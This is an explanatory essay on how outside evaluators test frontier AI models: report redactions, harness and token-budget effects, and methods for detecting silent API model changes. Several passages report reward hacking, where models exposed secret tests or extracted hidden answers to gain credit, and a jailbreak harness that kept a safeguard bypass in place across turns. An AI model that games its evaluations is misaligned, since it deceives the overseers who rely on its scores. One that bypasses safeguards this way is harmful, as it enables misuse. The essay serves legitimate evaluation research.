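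UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. That month, Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the two institutes. After their testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its filters, Anthropic redesigned the filter system instead of just blocking that attack. A test that recorded only a failure rate would have given its engineers much less information for the redesign.

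Find-and-fix testing is most valuable before release, when a flaw has not yet harmed any customers. Repeated rounds also show how quickly the developer responds and whether its repairs work against variants of the reported attack, which matters because the developer will face new attacks for as long as it sells the product.

Repeated rounds of testing and fixing make the final safeguards harder to measure, for the same reason that repeated submissions distort a benchmark. The developer learns from each report what the tester tends to try, and may end up with a filter that stops that tester's attacks better than other people's. A retest is more convincing if it includes attacks the developer has never seen, preferably from people who did not take part in the earlier rounds.

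Even then, the result needs careful wording. If a tester sends 200 fresh harmful requests and none succeeds, the true failure rate for requests of that kind could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and one universal jailbreak can make every request succeed. For safeguards, the time skilled people spent searching is often more informative than a percentage. UK AISI needed six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If the same experts had then searched a repaired version for 60 hours without finding another, the report could have stated both figures, the version and the testers' level of access, but it could not have claimed that no jailbreak existed.

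The report should also preserve what the testers found before the repair. METR has done this when reviewing documents, which a developer can also correct before publication. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and judged the Risk Report's own evidence inadequate. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

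Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR published its original review alongside one updated for the planned changes, and advised readers to refer to the original. METR (2026) had also published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version. Publishing both reviews let readers see what the reviewers had objected to and what the developer had done about it, whereas a single review of the corrected version would have made the first draft look better than it was.

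### Who approves the text

Developers have legitimate reasons to read an evaluator's report before publication, since it may contain trade secrets, instructions for an attack, or mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing them from unduly influencing the conclusions. In practice, keeping corrections separate from undue influence has often depended on trust.

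OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

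According to METR employee Lucas Sato, a developer's review of one report removed material including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. That date matches the evaluation of GPT-5. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. However, long extracts from a model's reasoning help readers judge whether the evaluator interpreted it correctly.

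Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could similarly veto their review or redact any part of it. The company did neither, and their conclusions stayed the same. METR had also seen both the redacted and unredacted drafts when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it knew what the public was missing. None of this shows that a developer has suppressed an unwelcome finding. However, a veto can influence an evaluator who expects it, even if the company never uses it, and readers can't detect that influence.

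The developer also writes the text around an outside tester's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It states in the next sentence that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR warned in its summary of the tests, published the same day, that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's wording is defensible, because a finding can be consistent with a claim without confirming it, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

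### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. METR could not have answered that question by testing one model through an API, because the answer depends on how Anthropic's staff work and what its unreleased models can do.

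The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and received no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw: the stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

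Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

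Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration.

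The stated reason is plausible. Details of a successful training method could help competitors build stronger models sooner, which would be a safety problem if those models were dangerous. But the details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed without seeing them. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that evidence, readers cannot judge METR's interpretation for themselves.

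They can still check part of the argument. METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

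Outsiders can test the released models and question these choices, but the scores of unreleased models come from Anthropic. Those scores strongly affect the result. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. METR has since disclosed that "Model 3 Early", one of the internal models in the assessment, was the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 it had tested in September. People with access to the launched model can now compare its scores with the snapshot's, allowing for any changes Anthropic made between the two.

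The access also let METR reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

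The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set an early-warning threshold for such an acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, which is better evidence of METR's independence than a favourable review would have been, although readers still cannot tell what the redacted passages would have added.

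Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued for more openness a few weeks before in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. A financial auditor can check private accounts against accepted rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the evidence means, and other researchers can improve that judgement only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic replies to this general concern that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators can see it on the public's behalf.

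A second evaluator could provide some of the missing scrutiny without making everything public. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report. Neither step would rule out deception by Anthropic, since the evaluator and legislators would still depend on records the company had selected or produced. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out significant deception only at a level of assurance that is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

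OpenAI has begun a similar programme, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Giving assessors more access will not by itself let others repeat their work. If Anthropic keeps the September snapshot of Mythos 5.2, another group could run METR's tasks on it and compare the results, but nobody can use the redacted report to repeat METR's analysis of the internal data.

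## Developers' help in drawing out a model's abilities

An evaluator with access to a model must still learn how to get good work from it. The developer usually knows how already, because it has run the model for months with different prompts, tools and budgets. But the developer is also being tested, so people disagree about how much of its advice an evaluator should take.

The main argument for accepting developers' help is that a test can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model could break into a company's network, but the evaluator's harness discards old messages during long tasks. The model loses the passwords it has found, and the evaluator records a failure. The developer then releases the model without extra safeguards, and criminals with a better harness discover the ability. If the test had overestimated the model, the developer would only have built some safeguards it did not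 need. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that companies' own teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders contribute independence and other methods.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook supports this view. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" because a score doesn't measure an ability that the harness or budget kept the model from showing. OpenAI recommends the strongest harness only for claims about what a system can do or whether its safeguards withstand an attack. For comparisons, it prefers one shared harness, or a few standard ones that the evaluator picks beforehand.

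OpenAI uses compaction to illustrate the danger of under-elicitation. Compaction preserves the important parts of a long run when the full record no longer fits in the model's working memory. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

Attackers can build harnesses too. When UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write a custom harness that kept the successful bypass in place across turns and applied it to each new malicious request. A tester who only typed prompts by hand might have judged the attack less serious.

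OpenAI also wants reports to give the cost per success, since a model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous. If an attempt costs $200 and works 5% of the time, an attacker pays $4,000 per success on average, which many criminal groups could afford.

OpenAI gives evaluators specific guidance on drawing out its models' best performance. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, because customers are likely to use the models that way. This is a reasonable request for OpenAI's own models, because testing through a bare interface that does worse than the product would understate what any customer can already do. Evaluators are still free to try a stronger setup.

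OpenAI also suggests that the open-source version of Codex could serve as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Anyone can inspect the code, but this suggestion is harder to accept than the other one because OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models. A rival's model might do worse in it for reasons unrelated to ability.

### What a larger budget reveals

The best evidence that set-up matters comes from UK AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models. The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites for a tenfold increase in token budget comes from tests on UK AISI's "cyber ranges", or simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

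McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using one simple harness with compaction. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. The table compares results at the usual published budget (or the top of the range, where published budgets vary) with those at the study's largest budget.

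| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
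| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, so the small budget there did not lower scores much with this harness. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

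Models in this study could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a single correct one counted as a success. Allowing multiple submissions raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the gain was 9.3 points when the model received no feedback and 25.2 when it was told whether each answer was right. A hacker can often give a model that feedback, since a break-in either works or fails, but someone asking a medical question can't, because they don't know the answer. Evaluators therefore need to check whether real users would have the same help before treating the higher score as a realistic measure of ability.

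A tight token budget also distorts comparisons between old and new models. UK AISI found that when the time a human would take on a task doubled, the fewest tokens any agent needed for it rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to solve those tasks.

To measure the effect, UK AISI calculated the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. An evaluator who used only the lower budget would have underestimated both the latest models and the speed of progress.

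More tokens do not help indefinitely. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer runs eventually stopped improving results, but it left out methods that compress earlier work, such as compaction. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found continued but shrinking gains. At the largest budgets, starting new sessions improved results more per token than extending an old one. A developer's advice on how to divide a token budget may therefore be as valuable as its advice on the budget's size.

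### Do developers' own harnesses do better?

The evidence for developers' harnesses is weaker than the evidence for budgets. METR (2026) compared two of these harnesses with its own general-purpose ones on its software tasks. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

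METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, but Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the developers' tools showed no sign of a large advantage.

This may be because Claude Code and Codex are designed for interactive use, with people correcting them along the way, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR also checked for faults of its own and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, so it rescored them. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

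This is consistent with OpenAI's finding about compaction, which concerned a later model on long cyberattacks. METR also tested the companies' standard products with minor modifications, and engineers who know a model's weaknesses might suggest something more effective for a particular task. But the comparison shows that evaluators shouldn't assume a developer's harness is stronger just because the developer made it.

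### Shortcuts that raise the score

A set-up that produces a higher score does not always measure ability more accurately. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", its usual measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell by more than half, to about 6 hours, which is about as large an effect as many changes in budget have.

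GPT-5.6 Sol took such shortcuts in METR's tests, and its estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR excluded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but too few of the long tasks remained for this to be useful.

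Neither counting a cheating run as a success nor counting it as a failure is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Finding the flaw in the test also takes skill, which matters to anyone worried about hacking.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Adding one sentence to the prompt at a developer's suggestion could therefore change the estimate by hours, even if the sentence had no effect on what the model can do.

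### The case for a fixed harness

If each developer tunes the harness for its own model, a difference in scores may reflect the skill and effort that went into the tuning. A shared harness removes this source of variation. To get this benefit, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness in its regular tracking of cyber abilities, although it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models would solve so many of the tasks that UK AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

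Advice from the tested company can also raise or lower the score, depending on which suits the company. A company that hopes to stay below a threshold for dangerous abilities can recommend a mediocre set-up and describe it as the best available. The evaluator would find this hard to detect, because it asked for advice on what it didn't know. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should be independent and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator without equity may still depend on the company for technical knowledge.

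Developers' advice also extends beyond the harness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside safety assessors to use. Such a list can direct scarce experts to the most serious risks, but a company that helps choose what is tested can also draw attention away from its weak areas.

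METR's procedure deals with part of the problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. This separation limits how far anyone can tune the harness to the test tasks. A developer could advise on the development set without seeing the test set, which would protect the score from inflation but not from deliberately poor advice.

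Using the same harness for every model can also bias a comparison. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either harness for both would have favoured one model. METR instead chooses a harness for each model from a small set. It has occasionally modified the harness itself, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that it made slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Although the evaluator made these changes, they affect comparability in the same way as changes by the developer and should equally be reported.

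Official guidance gives only limited help with the choice. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises advice from an international network of government institutes. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings to measure a model's abilities fairly, and to record the ones they used. But the guidance does not cover agents, for which the choice of harness matters most.

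### When the evaluator changes its own test

Evaluators also have to change their tests as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, revised 53 of the old ones and moved everything to new software. It then retested 14 of its 33 models and published the old and new estimates side by side.

With a new test, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with the old figure of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 would suggest that GPT-5 could handle tasks 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 1.8 when both models are measured with the new test and 1.5 when both are measured with the old one.

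The margins of error around these estimates are wide, and METR considers most of the new figures consistent with the old ones. But under the revised estimates, the best models' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, rather than every 165.

METR also checked how much of the change came from the new software by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was higher in the new one. A comparison on the new tasks found only minor differences. Changing one thing at a time allowed METR to conclude that the tasks and random variation explained most of the change.

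METR did not re-test some models because they were no longer publicly available, and others because the harness would have needed major changes. Some corrections do not require new runs. In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Older models' estimates changed less, so the mistake had exaggerated the progress from older to recent models. A developer that made such a correction to its own score would attract suspicion. METR avoided most of that by giving the date of the correction, the reason for it and the size of its effect.

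### One model under two harnesses

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives models A and B the same 200 cyber tasks, a standard harness and 10 million tokens per task. A solves 88 tasks and B solves 108. A's developer objects that the harness lacks compaction. The developer helps the evaluator add compaction and improve the prompt, using 20 separate practice tasks. The evaluator then runs A on the 200 tasks with the tuned harness and 50 million tokens per task. A appears to solve 124, but reviewers reject eight as shortcuts. To separate the effect of the tuned harness from that of the larger token budget, the evaluator also runs A in the standard harness with 50 million tokens per task. Reviewers find no shortcuts in the other runs.

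| Set-up for model A | Tasks solved | Sentence that the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, 10 million tokens | 88 (44%) | "In the same harness and with the same budget, A solved 44% of the tasks and B solved 54%." |
| Standard harness, 50 million tokens | 104 (52%) | "With five times the budget and no other change, A solved 52%." |
| Tuned harness, 50 million tokens | 116 (58%) | "With compaction, a prompt developed with its maker's help and 50 million tokens, A solved 58%, not counting eight successes by shortcut." |

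The table doesn't support the claim that A outperforms B, 58% to 54%, because B had neither the extra tokens nor the developer's help. Using the middle row, A's 14-point gain can be divided into eight points from the larger token budget and six from tuning the harness. Without that row, the developer could credit its harness with the whole gain. The division depends on the order of the changes, though. Compaction matters mainly in long runs, so tuning the harness first, at 10 million tokens, might not have improved the score.

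Reporting both scores lets buyers compare A and B under equal conditions and lets safety officials see what A does with more support. It does not settle which score should have consequences. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards above 50%, for example, A is below the threshold in the standard set-up and above it in the tuned one. For a dangerous ability, the higher valid score should count if a realistic attacker could afford the set-up that produced it, since attackers have no reason to use the standard harness.

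The tuned score also doesn't show how hard the developer tried. If A's developer had withheld its best ideas, the table would look just as thorough but have a lower figure in the last row. An evaluator can test the developer's advice by trying to get a higher score with its own harness. If it succeeds, the developer's set-up was not the best available. Failure is some evidence that the advice was good, though a weak evaluator would also fail.

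Readers would learn more from scores at several token budgets than from two isolated results. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over the tokens used, and comparing generations of models at the same token counts. If the curve has levelled off by the end, more tokens will probably not help in that harness, but a different harness still might. Such curves are expensive to produce, so UK AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

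Those methods suit tasks that a computer can score. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new, more open-ended tasks, in which models had to design AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models may lack the judgement for such work, or they may have needed better instructions. Finding out which would take many more attempts with different prompts, and an expert would have to read every result.

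## Changes after the test and how to detect them

Developers can change a system after its release as well as during a test. Customers usually see only a name, such as "GPT-5", which can stay the same when the system changes. Anyone who relies on an old safety test therefore needs to know whether the name still refers to the system the evaluator tested.

### One name, several systems

Providers can change the model itself by training it further or quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing power. They can also rewrite the system prompt, tighten a filter, reduce how much reasoning the model can do, or change the routing of requests to models or machines. A company's chatbot may have different instructions and filters from its API, even though both use the same model name.

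Some of these changes are public. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, so the updates were not silent, but readers still need the date of a "deepseek-chat" test to tell which release was tested.

Changes to the settings and software around a model can also affect how it performs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, which lowered one test result by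 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. None of them affected the API, so an evaluator testing the same models there would have seen no difference.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored how well outsiders can follow such changes at nine companies that serve their own models. Their scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

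| What outsiders can find or do | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| See a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 |
| Choose a fixed version, according to the documentation | 5 |
| Look up which version a general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Learn exactly which version the safety evaluation tested | 1, in part |
| Match an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

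The last row matters most for a chain of custody. An API response usually includes a model name, but outsiders have only the company's word that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the safety evaluation. For GPT-5, OpenAI's system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API uses different names for its dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested.

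Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the released model.

Outsiders may also lack permission to check. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, even though the company came second on the scorecard.

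A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached the same conclusion. Presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, it reviewed documents from seven developers and six hosting companies, none of which met its full criterion for a chain of custody. It also included four small experiments, one of which repeated fixed prompts for 30 days. Behaviour varied with the language, the host and the date, but the causes remained unclear because there was no link to a tested version.

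Both audits judge companies by public documents, so a zero means that outsiders cannot check the link. The company may still have excellent internal records, and it may not have changed anything. In *Silent Updates*, one person assigned all the scores, although a co-author then checked the evidence for them. The totals also combine points for very different things, such as naming the tested version and giving long notice before retiring a model, so the individual answers are more informative than the ranking.

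OpenAI's API has offered a more detailed identifier, the "system fingerprint", which is supposed to indicate the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings for six model names. Even the steadiest, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. The study did not compare the answers, so many of these fingerprints may reflect a different machine or a minor software update with no noticeable effect. But a tester cannot use an identifier that changes this often to tell whether an old result still applies. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

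Model behavior can differ under the same version name. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of accessing Google's Gemini that behaved differently even when both reported the same version. On one of them, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer cannot tell which.

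### Comparing samples of answers

Outsiders can instead look for changes in the answers. A single pair of answers shows little, because models choose their words partly by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole samples:

1. The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a reference system, such as the version an evaluator tested. The tester then does the same with the system now in use.
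2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character. This is a crude measure of similarity, but it is quick to calculate.
3. The program averages the similarity within each sample and between the two samples, then calculates

   D = (average within the first) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between them).

If the system has not changed, answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample, and D is close to zero. The program shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two samples many times and recalculates D each time. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes at the 5% level that the systems differ.

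In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as quantization, but it was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost at most $1. One of the three researchers had co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

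The test can detect both trivial and large differences, and D gives some idea of their size. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass does not guarantee that a service provides the model it claims to, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider could also send some requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this greatly weakens statistical tests.

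Newer methods are better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a few hundred requests to detect the substitution of 10% of answers, and kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all 26 honest endpoints. The method runs on the tester's own computer to calculate how likely the answers are, so it is best suited to models with downloadable weights.

### Tracking a single token

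Some APIs give ordinary customers token probabilities, a form of grey-box access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to make monitoring far cheaper. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over many requests and compared the averages from two periods. They then shuffled the measurements between the periods to judge whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

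Almost any change to a model's weights slightly alters its output probabilities for every prompt, so a one-letter prompt is enough to detect the change. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with downloadable weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This suggests that many of the fingerprint changes were harmless, although the monitoring took place in 2025, before the fingerprint study. The researchers also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so these cases remain unconfirmed.

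*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. The researchers searched for prompts at which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but in a near tie, tiny fluctuations can produce either one. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

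Using this method, the researchers found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### Re-running fixed questions

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, repeating a fixed set of prompts. It converts the answers to numbers and compares their distribution with an earlier one. In controlled trials with hourly checks, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a small change of temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

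In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it did not show whether the change mattered to customers. To check whether a particular behaviour has changed, the tester needs questions that elicit that behaviour.

Suppose that a chatbot refused 4% of harmless medical questions when an evaluator tested it, and the evaluator wants to know if the rate has since risen to 8%. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power). In the standard formula for comparing two proportions, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

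n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The evaluator therefore needs about 550 prompts for each snapshot, and would expect 22 refusals from the old snapshot and 44 from the new. With only 200 prompts per snapshot, the chance of detecting the rise falls to about 39%. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 prompts per snapshot, so a small safety test can easily miss a modest change.

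The formula assumes a separate random set of prompts for each snapshot. A paired test, which runs both snapshots on the same prompts, often needs fewer. If the update causes new refusals on 5% of the prompts and removes old ones on 1%, the net rise is still four points, but about 290 prompts are enough. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes such paired tests on a frozen set of safety questions, because an update can improve the total score while bringing back failures that the previous version had avoided.

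*RADE* (2026) recommends reporting the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. In the paired example, this share is 6%, while the net rise is only four points. However, the share would not include an answer that changed from safe to dangerous advice, so someone also has to check the content.

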